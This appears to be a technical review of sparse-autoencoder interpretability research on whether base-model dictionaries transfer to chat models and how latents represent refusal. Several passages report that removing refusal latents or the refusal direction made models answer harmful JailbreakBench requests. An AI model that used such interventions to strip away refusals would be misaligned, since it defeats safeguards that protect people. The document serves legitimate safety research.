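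An SAE trained on a base model can fit a chat model poorly at the end of the network. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested an SAE from Qwen-Scope, a public release trained on Qwen's base models, on the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B. The test used 549 prompts that the model had refused or answered wrongly. After the last block, the SAE explained 50% of the variance, and its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the real activations. A previous check gave 82% and 0.90, but it used activations from four blocks earlier, which the SAE was not meant for.

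Even so, intervening on the latents the study had picked out flipped the model's behaviour in all 30 trials. An SAE can reconstruct activations badly on average and still contain latents that control a behaviour, so a poor score does not prove that it is useless for a particular purpose. The GPT-4o SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses activations from the middle layer, where the evidence for transfer is strongest.

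Chat training is only one kind of fine-tuning. A 2024 course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested public base-model SAEs on a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics problems and a Gemma v1 2B model fine-tuned on Python code. It first measured how similar the base and fine-tuned models' activations were, to guess how well the SAEs would transfer.

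| Model | Cosine similarity to base activations | Rise in loss, base model | Rise in loss, fine-tuned model | Explained variance, base model | Explained variance, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.965 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 68% | 58% |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 0.669 | 0.51 | 4.21 | 97% | −1,027% |

The guess was right in both cases. Measuring similarity takes little compute and needs no new SAE, so it is a sensible first check before applying a public dictionary to a fine-tuned model, though two examples are too few to establish a reliable rule. The Gemma result also doesn't isolate the effect of Python training, because the developer started from the chat version of Gemma v1, to which base-model SAEs already failed to transfer.

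The project also compared how individual latents responded in the two versions of each model. For Mistral, the average correlation between a latent's activations before and after fine-tuning was 0.958. For Gemma it was 0.39, but about a tenth of the latents still had correlations above 0.8, and the project leaves open whether these are meaningful or noise. All these tests used each SAE's own training text, so they did not cover the mathematics model doing mathematics or the Python model writing Python. The Alpaca test was meant to fill the same gap for chat models.

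Explained variance is safer to compare between SAEs within one study than across studies, because a small difference in the formula can change the result a great deal. One such difference is whether a study subtracts the mean activation before computing the variance. If a coordinate has mean 3 and variance 1, and an SAE's mean squared error on it is 0.5, the usual formula gives an explained variance of $1 - 0.5/1 = 50\%$. Without subtracting the mean, the result is $1 - 0.5/(3^2+1) = 95\%$, because the SAE gets credit for reproducing a constant.

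### How a good average can hide a missing behaviour

Suppose that 1 reply in 100 is a refusal, that replies are 200 tokens long, and that whether the model refuses depends on one of those tokens. Then the behaviour rests on 1 token in 20,000. Now suppose that an SAE loses refusal completely, and that splicing it in raises the loss at that token by 10, which makes the correct word about 22,000 times less likely. The average loss rises by

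$$\frac{10}{20\,000}=0.0005$$

Mistral's own SAE raised the average loss on its replies by 0.30, so the effect of a total failure on refusals would be far too small to notice. Explained variance is no more sensitive. If the missing direction made up a tenth of the variance at that token, overall explained variance would drop by 0.0005 percentage points.

Alpaca's instructions are mostly ordinary requests that a chat model has no reason to refuse, so the 50 replies may contain few refusals, if any. A larger test set does not solve this, because the share of refusals stays the same. The test has to concentrate on refusals. Lieberum and colleagues suggest evaluating SAEs on "multi-turn and targeted rollouts" as future work.

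Where the SAEs are inserted also matters. When the July 2024 team inserted them only at the reply's tokens, the chat model still processed the whole prompt with its real activations, including those at the last prompt token, where researchers measure the refusal direction. An SAE that destroyed the refusal direction at that token could therefore have passed the rollout test.

Another problem with loss recovered is that nearly any reconstruction beats zeroed activations, as seen earlier with Qwen. Zeroing Mistral's middle layer gave a loss of 10.37 on the Pile, about the same as guessing at random among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary ($\ln 32\,000\approx 10.37$). A loss recovered of 99% therefore means that the SAE closed 99% of the gap in loss between random guessing and the real model, and a model can close most of that gap by learning basic grammar and vocabulary.

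With Mistral's own SAE, loss recovered fell only from 99.01% on the Pile to 97.67% on rollouts, even though the rise in loss nearly quadrupled, from 0.08 to 0.30. Splicing in the SAE made the correct next token 8% less likely on the Pile and 26% less likely in the model's own replies. The team acknowledged that zeroing is an unrealistic baseline and pointed to a stricter measure, which converts the rise in loss into the amount of training compute effectively wasted.

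Loss recovered also changes little with the amount of text used to train an SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with about 64,000 latents on Qwen3-8B. An SAE trained on a random sample of 5 million tokens recovered 98.4% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million recovered 98.9% at almost the same L0. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 50 times in the larger set and would probably be absent from the smaller one. Such a small difference in loss recovered is a poor guide to whether a dictionary contains rare concepts, which may determine whether it is useful for studying assistants.

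*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base-model SAEs for five layers of a Gemma model with a second set made by fine-tuning their dictionaries on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two sets gave similar losses on the Pile, and the chat-tuned set did better on Alpaca rollouts by an amount the paper described as inconsequential. But the chat-tuned SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately, with a cosine similarity to the real direction of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the originals.

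The study calls that a slight improvement, and a cosine of 0.86 does mean that the original SAEs recovered much of the refusal direction. Squaring the cosines makes the difference look larger. About 26% of the squared length of the original SAEs' reconstruction points away from the true refusal direction, compared with 4% after the extra training. However, the extra training used both chat data and activations from the chat model instead of the base model, so the result does not show which of the two changes improved the reconstruction.

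## A controlled comparison on the refusal direction

In November 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested the effects of chat data and of the chat model separately in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, which they call an interim report of preliminary results. They trained two dictionaries for the same small chat model, one on web text and one on conversations, and measured how well each captured the refusal direction. The chat dictionary did better on every refusal test. When they repeated the training with the base model's activations, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

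### Same model, same settings, different text

Both SAEs were trained on the residual stream of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat at layer 13 of 24, where earlier work had found a refusal direction that was effective for steering. They had identical settings, including 32,768 latents, 400 million training tokens and the standard loss. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, with both the users' requests and the replies.

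The conversations replaced all of the web text, so the study compares mixture ratios of 0 and 1. It doesn't show what a 1% or 50% share of conversations would do.

Both training sets used Qwen's chat template, and each wrapped Pile document ended with the opening of an empty assistant turn. The web-text dictionary therefore trained on the same control tokens that end a real prompt, including the last one, which the refusal direction comes from. The dictionary's poor results can't be due to a lack of training on the template. The template may still have helped a little, but this is unclear without a second Pile dictionary trained on plain documents.

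A user's message is also usually much shorter than a document in the Pile, so the conversations contain many more ends of turns per million tokens. The larger number of these positions, rather than of harmful requests, might explain why the chat dictionary did better. But the web-text dictionary also learned latents for the ends of turns, which counts against this explanation.

On the standard measures, averaged over 20 random passages of 2,048 tokens from each source, the dictionaries scored as follows:

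| Dictionary trained on | Tested on | L0 | Loss recovered | Rise in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 57 | 96.18% | 0.390 | 81.16% |
| The Pile | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 75 | 95.07% | 0.502 | 75.42% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | The Pile | 71 | 93.66% | 0.616 | 74.15% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 97.11% | 0.280 | 80.81% |

Each dictionary did better than the other on the kind of text it was trained on, and used fewer active latents. The web-text dictionary left 30% more of the variance unexplained than the chat dictionary on conversations, and the chat dictionary left 35% more unexplained than the web-text dictionary on the Pile.

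Each dictionary preserved the model's predictions better on the kind of text it was trained on, but the relative gap was larger on documents. The web-text dictionary increased the loss on conversations by 29% more than the chat dictionary did, while the chat dictionary's increase on the Pile was more than twice as large as the web-text dictionary's. Training only on chat data therefore makes a dictionary worse for studying the model on documents.

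By these figures, the web-text dictionary looks usable on conversations, but it could still have lost the information that distinguishes requests the model will refuse from other requests.

### Rebuilding the direction

Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of instructions to compute the refusal direction, once from the model's activations ($r$) and once from each SAE's reconstructions of them ($\hat{r}$).

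This test ignores much of what explained variance counts. If each activation is its reconstruction plus an error $\varepsilon$, then

$$r-\hat{r}=\bar{\varepsilon}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\varepsilon}_{\text{harmless}}$$

where the bars denote averages over the prompts. An error that is the same on both kinds of prompt cancels, however large it is. What remains is the part of the error that depends on whether the request was harmful. An SAE with mediocre explained variance could therefore pass, and one with excellent explained variance could fail.

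The team compared the two vectors by cosine similarity and also by relative squared error:

$$\frac{\lVert r-\hat{r}\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores length, which matters here because the standard SAE design shrinks latent activations. If an SAE returned the right direction at half the right length, the cosine similarity would be 1, but the relative error would be 0.25.

The chat dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction much more accurately on both measures, even though it was the sparser of the two on conversations.

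### One latent against thirty-two

An accurate reconstruction is of little use for interpretation if it is spread over hundreds of latents. The next test therefore measured how few latents each dictionary needed. The decoder's bias is the same for both sets of prompts and cancels in the subtraction, so the reconstructed direction is a weighted sum of decoder columns:

$$\hat{r}=\sum_j \Delta_j\,d_j$$

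Here $d_j$ is the column of latent $j$, scaled to length one, and $\Delta_j$ is the latent's mean activation on the harmful prompts minus its mean activation on the harmless ones.

Kissane and colleagues ranked the latents by the absolute value of $\Delta_j$ and kept the columns of the top $k$. They then replaced the original weights with new ones, using linear regression to bring the weighted sum of these columns as close as possible to the true direction $r$. They repeated this for different values of $k$ to get a curve for each dictionary. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to approximate $r$ better than a single latent from the chat dictionary.

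A little geometry helps to interpret that number. With a single column, the best possible fit leaves a relative error of

$$1-\cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the column and $r$. With several columns at right angles to each other, the error is one minus the sum of their squared cosines. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chat latent has a cosine of 0.6 with $r$, which leaves an error of 0.64. For 32 equally aligned latents to do as well, each would need a cosine of only $0.6/\sqrt{32}\approx 0.11$. A latent at that angle is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. A researcher reading the 32 latents one at a time could easily fail to notice that together they had anything to do with refusal.

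The exact number depends on how the latents are ranked, however. $\Delta_j$ measures how differently a latent responds to the two sets of prompts, and a latent can respond very differently without its column pointing along $r$. In the web-text dictionary, the latent with the largest $\Delta_j$ was not the one best aligned with $r$, so ranking by alignment would have improved the start of that dictionary's curve. The chat dictionary would still have done better with a single latent, because the error then depends only on the latent's cosine with $r$, and the best-aligned chat latent had a much higher cosine than any latent in the web-text dictionary.

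### What the top latents respond to

To interpret the latents, the team looked at the passages that activated each one most strongly in about 4 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They describe these investigations as shallow and warn that the interpretations may be flawed. The three latents with the largest differences in each dictionary were:

| Dictionary | Latent | $\Delta_j$ | Where it activates |
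|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 25840 | 1.5459 | Control tokens at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Chat | 16770 | 0.9224 | The same, often where the request involves sexual content |
| Chat | 11816 | −0.7859 | Control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Web-text | 9542 | 1.1780 | Control tokens, but often at the end of an assistant's reply |
| Web-text | 26531 | 0.9934 | Line breaks and sometimes control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
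| Web-text | 12276 | −0.8421 | Control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |

The chat dictionary's latents make the refusal direction interpretable. Two of them activate at the end of harmful requests, and one at the end of harmless requests. The second harmful-request latent activates more on one subject, so refusal may already have begun to split by topic at this dictionary width.

Both dictionaries have a latent for the end of a harmless instruction, with $\Delta_j$ of similar size, so training on documents in a chat template was apparently enough to produce it. That training did not produce an equally clear latent for the end of a harmful request. In its place, the dictionary has a latent associated with the end of a reply, though its training data contained no replies, and another associated with line breaks and chemistry. The chemistry latent may rank highly because some of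 the harmful instructions concern chemicals, and a difference in means includes anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including subject matter.

Interpreting both dictionaries' latents on conversations gives the chat dictionary some advantage, because it was trained on that kind of text. The web-text latents might be easier to interpret on web pages. But a researcher who wants to explain a chat model's refusals needs latents that can be interpreted in conversations.

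The web-text latent best aligned with the refusal direction, latent 25271, activates on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and is not specific to the end of the request. Kissane and colleagues speculate that it represents references to harm in general, as we would expect from the frequency argument for a dictionary trained on web text. On 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts, removing the chat dictionary's best-aligned latent bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the web-text dictionary's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

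### The text mattered more than the model

The first two SAEs learned from the chat model's activations. The team then trained two more on activations from the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, one with the Pile and one with LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the same tokens, settings and template. On their own kinds of text, these SAEs did about as well as the first two. The LMSYS-Chat-1M SAE explained 80.07% of the variance with an L0 of 54, and the Pile SAE explained 79.33% with an L0 of 56.

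That made four SAEs, one for each combination of model and text. The team tested all four on the same refusal direction, taken from the chat model. The most informative comparison is between the two that each had one ingredient right:

| | Trained on the Pile | Trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat model's activations** | Right model, wrong text | Right model, right text |
| **Base model's activations** | Wrong model, wrong text | Wrong model, right text |

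The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. It also had a latent that aligned better with the direction than any latent in the other SAE.

That one comparison is enough to rank the two ingredients. Let $S$ be an SAE's cosine similarity score, labelled by model and text. Then

$$S_{\text{base, LMSYS}}-S_{\text{chat, Pile}}=\left(S_{\text{chat, LMSYS}}-S_{\text{chat, Pile}}\right)-\left(S_{\text{chat, LMSYS}}-S_{\text{base, LMSYS}}\right)$$

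The first bracket is the gain from switching the text to conversations, and the second is the gain from switching the activations to the chat model's. The left side is positive, so the gain from the text is larger. The same conclusion follows if both gains are measured from the base-model SAE trained on the Pile, so it doesn't depend on whether the text or the activations change first.

The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M may explain how an SAE can learn the refusal direction from a model that nobody has trained to refuse. They contain refusals by other assistants, and a base model processing them has to predict when a refusal is coming. Its activations could therefore already differ between the end of a harmful request and the end of a harmless one. If chat training mainly strengthens that difference, the result fits the re-weighting hypothesis that Lieberum and colleagues proposed for Gemma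 2. Neither team tested this explanation of the refusal result.

The ranking probably doesn't hold for every model. On the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, a base-model SAE did far worse than guessing the average activation, and better text seems unlikely to fix a failure that large. For Qwen, the choice between the base and chat models may matter unusually little. If Qwen1.5's pretraining data contained as much conversation as Galichin and colleagues suspect Qwen2.5's did, its base and chat versions may have been unusually similar.

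Kissane and colleagues also cite an earlier claim by McGrath about a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. He reported that SAEs trained on the chat model with LMSYS-Chat-1M produced the most effective features for chat applications, and that either a non-chat dataset or a non-chat model worked less well. This supports the view that the training text matters, but it also suggests that chat data does not fully make up for training on a non-chat model.

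### Requests without replies

Another SAE, trained only on the users' instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M (about 100 million tokens, with no replies), still reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE. It also did better on many of the other tests, with a quarter as much training text. The chat SAE's advantage therefore does not depend on having a large amount of conversation.

This result also makes it less of a problem that other models wrote the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M. If an SAE can learn the refusal direction without any replies, it doesn't need replies from a particular model. This makes sense because the direction comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Kissane and colleagues give the same reason for not having Qwen generate its own replies.

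The argument doesn't extend to behaviour that develops during a reply, such as how a model words its refusal or whether it changes course halfway through. Training an SAE only on requests gives it no examples of such behaviour, and training it on other models' replies gives it examples that may not resemble what the model under study would do. The refusal direction is therefore an unusually favourable test for training on requests alone.

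### How much one pair of dictionaries can show

Kissane and colleagues had hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely. They recommend considering a specialised SAE when an existing one fails on a safety-relevant task. The experiment supports this modest recommendation, but the broader conclusion about reusable SAEs needs evidence from more than one small model.

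They trained a single SAE for each combination of model and text, without varying the random seed or the strength of the sparsity penalty. The seed can greatly affect which latents an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* describes SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, in which only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. Latents also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models. Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind used in the Qwen experiment, were more stable than TopK SAEs, so the seed may be less of a concern there.

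The findings about particular latents are more likely to be due to chance than the finding about the reconstructed direction. A different random seed might have given the web-text dictionary a better refusal latent or the chat dictionary a worse one. The reconstructed direction combines every latent that responds differently to the two sets of prompts, so it should depend less on any single latent.

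Three separately trained SAEs that used chat data (the main chat SAE, the base-model version and the one trained on requests alone) all beat the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, and it is unlikely that all three were lucky. But all three comparisons use the same Pile SAE, so if it was unusually bad, they would all exaggerate the benefit of chat data. Training a few more Pile SAEs with different seeds would have taken little compute and could have ruled this out.

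The sparsity penalty is less of a concern. A weaker penalty would have let the web-text dictionary reconstruct conversations more accurately, but only by activating more latents. It already activated more latents than the chat dictionary and still explained less of the variance.

It is uncertain whether the result carries over to newer designs. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs might recover more of the direction's length, but they would still have to learn a suitable latent from the same text. The project began when Krzyzanowski noticed that a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, trained on pretraining text for Gemma 2 2B, needed many latents to represent the refusal direction. This suggests that the problem is not limited to Qwen or to the older design, although that SAE was not compared with one trained on chat data.

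The comparison's largest gap is that it did not test the effect of dictionary width. The web-text dictionary had about 33,000 latents, which is small by current standards, and a wider one might have included latents for refused requests.

### Evidence since 2024

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison on a larger model or with wider dictionaries, and there appears to be no contrary result. Later work covers parts of the question, usually without the control needed to isolate the effect of the training text.

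The nearest thing to a replication is in an appendix to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, where extra training on LMSYS-Chat-1M made the SAEs' reconstruction of the refusal direction more accurate. This extends the finding to Gemma 2 2B, a model several times the size of Kissane's, and to SAEs with the JumpReLU design. The appendix does not test whether the direction also became sparser.

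The appendix also gives the loss for each layer. Subtracting the loss of the untouched model gives the rise that each SAE caused:

| Layer | Replies, original SAE | Replies, after chat training | Pile, original SAE | Pile, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.280 | 0.146 |
| 13 | 0.165 | 0.036 | 0.314 | 0.216 |
| 14 | 0.179 | 0.029 | 0.291 | 0.329 |
| 15 | 0.146 | 0.022 | 0.128 | 0.075 |
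| 16 | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.194 | 0.125 |

The extra training removed between 74% and 85% of the rise in loss on the model's replies to Alpaca instructions. The paper discounts this gain partly because its method looks for latents in the prompt, not the reply. The gain could matter to a researcher who studies replies.

The loss on the Pile improved at four of the five layers, unlike on Qwen, where the chat dictionary raised the loss on web text by more than twice as much as the web-text dictionary did. An SAE trained first on web text may keep much of what it learned when it then trains on conversations. But the switch from the base model's activations to the chat model's could also improve the fit on any text. A control set of SAEs that continued training on web text with the chat model's activations would show how much of each gain came from the conversations.

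Other work shows how dictionaries trained without chat data represent refusal, but not whether chat data would change that representation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. These were trained on documents in a chat template, as Kissane's web-text dictionary was. The team built steering directions by averaging the columns of refusal-related latents. Ten latents worked best, and smaller sets gave unstable results. Refusal may therefore be spread over several latents in those dictionaries too, although the study also covered many more kinds of refusal, such as declining a request that is too vague to answer.

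In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, an SAE trained on a base model split a refusal direction for Qwen3-1.7B into latents for a standard refusal opening, apologies, official language and hedging. These are all common on the web, so the result is roughly as expected if a dictionary assembles refusal from familiar styles of writing. However, the model was refusing questions it could not answer, not harmful requests.

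The web-text SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives an idea of the scale a serious test of width would need. It had 64 times as many latents as Kissane's dictionaries and trained on 340 times as many tokens, with a similar number of latents active per token (64). It proved useful on chat models, which shows that a very wide web-text dictionary can contain latents relevant to an assistant's behaviour. But there was no chat-trained SAE of the same size to compare it with, so the result doesn't show whether such a dictionary represents refusal as well as one trained on conversations would.

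*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses more specialised data than Kissane's team did. It describes an SAE for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained only on 134,218 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The SAE has 12,288 latents at layer 10, with 40 active per token. The researchers chose latents related to refusal using a separate set of 11,000 prompts, some from sources that the SAE had not trained on, to avoid picking latents for general features of language. The harmless half of the training prompts gives the SAE some contrast, but such a dataset may still leave refusal and harmfulness entangled.

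## Comparing individual latents in base and chat models

To find out whether a chat model's refusals reuse concepts from its base model, researchers have applied the base model's dictionary to the chat model to see which latents activate differently. They have also trained a single dictionary on both models to look for latents that only the chat model uses.

### Old latents in new contexts

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents activate, which they call feature drift. Using the base model's SAE on tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed markedly, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either:

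$$\frac{|A_{\text{base}}\cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}}\cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs always have 100 latents active, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

The team then studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, using the base-model SAE for layer 15, which had 65,536 latents and 2 billion training tokens. The researchers gave harmful and harmless instructions to both models and ranked the latents, separately for each model, by how much more they activated on the harmful ones. They then combined the decoder columns of the top $k$ latents, choosing the weights to fit the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. The square of the resulting cosine similarity is the share of the direction's squared length that the combination captures:

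| Latents used ($k$) | Cosine, ranked on the chat model | Share captured | Cosine, ranked on the base model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% | 0.01 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.12 | 1% |
| 32 | 0.44 | 19% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.34 | 12% |

Only 5 of the top 64 latents were the same for both models.

Removing the 64-latent combination from the chat model's activations made the model answer harmful requests. On 100 JailbreakBench prompts, the share of replies that a classifier judged safe fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when the team removed the real refusal direction. Removing the combination of latents ranked on the base model lowered the share only to about 70%. On 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, adding the first combination to the activations produced refusals about half the time, while adding the second did so less than 5% of the time.

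A dictionary trained on web text and a base model can therefore contain latents that control a chat model's refusals. But it took dozens of them, and even 64 captured only about a quarter of the refusal direction. This agrees with the Qwen comparison, in which the web-text dictionary needed more than 32 latents to outdo one chat latent. Galichin's dictionary had twice as many latents as the Qwen web-text dictionary and was trained on five times as much text.

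This poor approximation worked surprisingly well. If an activation points along the refusal direction, removing a vector that has a cosine of 0.51 with that direction leaves $1-0.51^2$, or 74%, of the activation's component along it. Much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may therefore be unnecessary for refusal, perhaps because it reflects their subject matter. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found something similar for questions that Qwen3-1.7B could not answer. Three candidate refusal directions were between 50° and 81° apart, yet pushing the activations along any of them replaced most confident wrong answers with the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of those openings led to a full refusal, so a change in the first word is a weak test of refusal.

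The method may also understate what the dictionary can do. It used only latents that activate more on harmful prompts and gave them only positive weights, which excludes any latent that activates at the end of a harmless instruction. Both Qwen dictionaries had such a latent among their top three.

The contrast between the two models is harder to interpret because their prompts were formatted differently. The chat model's prompts used its chat template, while the base model's ended with a line break after the instruction. This formatting, rather than chat training, could explain some of the difference between the two sets of latents. Giving the base model the templated prompts would help separate the two effects.

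### Small changes can switch many latents

A low overlap between active latents is not strong evidence that a model's concepts have changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows that an SAE's output can change a lot when the underlying activations barely change. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks, and used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs made for the original chat model. The study therefore compares a chat model before and after further training, not a base model with its chat version.

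After training on 2,000 examples about refusing harmful requests, the model's activations at layer 22 had an average cosine similarity of 0.980 with those before training, but the SAE's latent activations had a similarity of only 0.707. After training on a logical inference task, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557.

Chopra concludes that meaning changes substantially even though the activations are stable. That is possible, but a high cosine similarity can also overstate how similar the activations are. The activations $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but if the first coordinate is the same for every token, they have opposite signs in the only coordinate that varies. An SAE can represent the constant part with its bias and use its latents for the rest. A small change in activation can also cross a latent's threshold and switch it on or off. Adding random noise of the same size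 as the fine-tuning change would show how much of the drop in latent similarity is unrelated to meaning. Galichin's overlap measure needs the same control.

Chopra also reports that safety training disrupted more latents at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10), a pattern not found for the other tasks. But the method selected ten latents for each unusually disruptive direction of change, and it flagged three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The counts therefore don't measure how many latents safety training switched on or off in total.

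### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, so it can be used to look for latents that only one of them uses. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of chat data from LMSYS-Chat-1M and web text from FineWeb.

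For each token, the crosscoder takes both models' activations and computes one set of latent activations, $f_j$. Each latent has two decoder columns, one for each model:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b_{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b_{\text{chat}}$$

A latent whose base column has a length close to zero contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction of the base model's activations. Earlier work took this as a sign that the latent's concept was new to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its base column is at most a fifth as long as its chat column.

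Their first crosscoder was trained with a penalty that multiplied each latent's activation by the combined length of its two columns, then summed the results over all latents. It produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most were artefacts of the penalty. These artefacts can arise in two ways.

The penalty can shrink a base column to zero when a concept is present but weak in the base model. The concept then ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. This is an extreme form of the shrinkage that affects ordinary SAEs.

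The penalty can also split a shared concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction, with columns of length 1 and an activation of 2. One shared latent has a penalty of $2\times(1+1)=4$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together have a penalty of $2\times(1+0)+2\times(0+1)=4$. The reconstruction is also the same, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent.

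To detect both problems, the team asked how well a supposedly chat-only latent could account for the base model's activations. They found the scale factor $\beta$ that best fits the latent's contribution to each model's activations $x$, and took the ratio:

$$\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\lVert\beta f_j(i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-x(i)\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

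When a concept has the same strength in both models, $\nu$ compares how often the concept is present in each model when the latent is active. If the concept is always present in the chat model and present 40% of the time in the base model, $\nu$ is 0.4. A value near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means the models share it. The team calculated the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstructions, to detect split concepts, and for its errors, to detect shrunken ones. They counted a latent as chat-specific if the reconstruction ratio was below 0.5 and the error ratio was below 0.2.

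Most of the first crosscoder's chat-only latents failed this test. The team therefore trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of penalising their sum. Because this limits the number of active latents, splitting a concept between two latents uses up two of them, where a shared latent would use one. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. The same pattern appeared in models from the Llama 3 family.

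### The latents that survived

The surviving latents relate to many parts of an assistant's job. Some activate when a user asks for a summary, specifies the length of a reply or states something false. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation reached 57 on a question asking the model when it had been scared, but only 16 on a question about when people are scared.

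Even with chat data in its training text, the crosscoder represented refusal with several latents that have different triggers, rather than with a single latent. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another reached an activation of 48 when a user expressed dislike of French people but stayed at zero on a question about building a bomb.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected latents, and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the next-token predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. On the first nine tokens after the opening token of a reply, where the base and chat models differ most, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-ranked latents halved the gap in predictions, while adding the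 other half reduced it by only 6%.

About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's activations at only those tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, closed as much of the gap as the more chat-specific half of the latents did. This makes it more important to include the template in a dictionary's training text, though wrapping web documents in the template would not supply the requests that such latents respond to.

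Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about how the two models differ as the part it reconstructed.

These results do not necessarily contradict feature drift, even though one study finds latents specific to the chat model and the other finds old latents in new contexts, because a chat-only latent does not have to be a new direction. If both models represent a concept in the same way, but only the chat model activates it in certain contexts, an ideal crosscoder would use a chat-only latent for those contexts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell new concepts from existing ones that the chat model activates in different contexts.

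Their first crosscoder contains some apparent examples of drift. In 109 pairs, a chat-only and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), and about 60% of these pairs activated mostly in different contexts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent was this close to a shared or base-only one. This counts against the simplest form of drift, in which chat training reuses a single existing direction in new contexts. A chat-specific latent could still combine several existing directions, as Galichin's 64-latent approximation does.

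### Finding refusal latents in existing dictionaries

Two studies searched existing SAEs for latents that cause refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* used Gemma Scope on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and Llama Scope on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Both sets of SAEs were trained on activations from base models.

The researchers took the ten latents in each layer whose decoder columns aligned best with the refusal direction. They then used gradients to estimate how much each latent affected the first word of the reply, and kept the 20 with the largest effect across all layers. Reversing the sign of these latents' activations made both models answer harmful requests.

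When the team instead chose 20 latents by how differently they activated on harmful and harmless prompts, the intervention cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 62% to 23%. With the combined method, accuracy fell only to 60%. Ranking by activation differences can therefore pick up many latents that have little to do with refusal. Galichin's team and the Qwen study both ranked latents in this general way, so they might have needed fewer latents with a better selection method than their results suggest.

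To separate harm from refusal, the researchers selected 20 latents for each of seven kinds of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. Seven latents appeared in all seven sets for Gemma, and ten did for Llama. Suppressing these shared latents made the models comply more often than suppressing the latents specific to one kind of harm, even on requests of that kind. The researchers therefore treat the shared latents as representing refusal and the others as representing harm.

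Many of the shared latents' descriptions concern caution, restrictions or the need for approval, but none mentions an assistant refusing a request. One example that activated these latents was a warning to "proceed with extreme caution", and such warnings are common on the web. In the chat models, the latents were most active on the control tokens at the end of a harmful request, which is the kind of change expected from feature drift.

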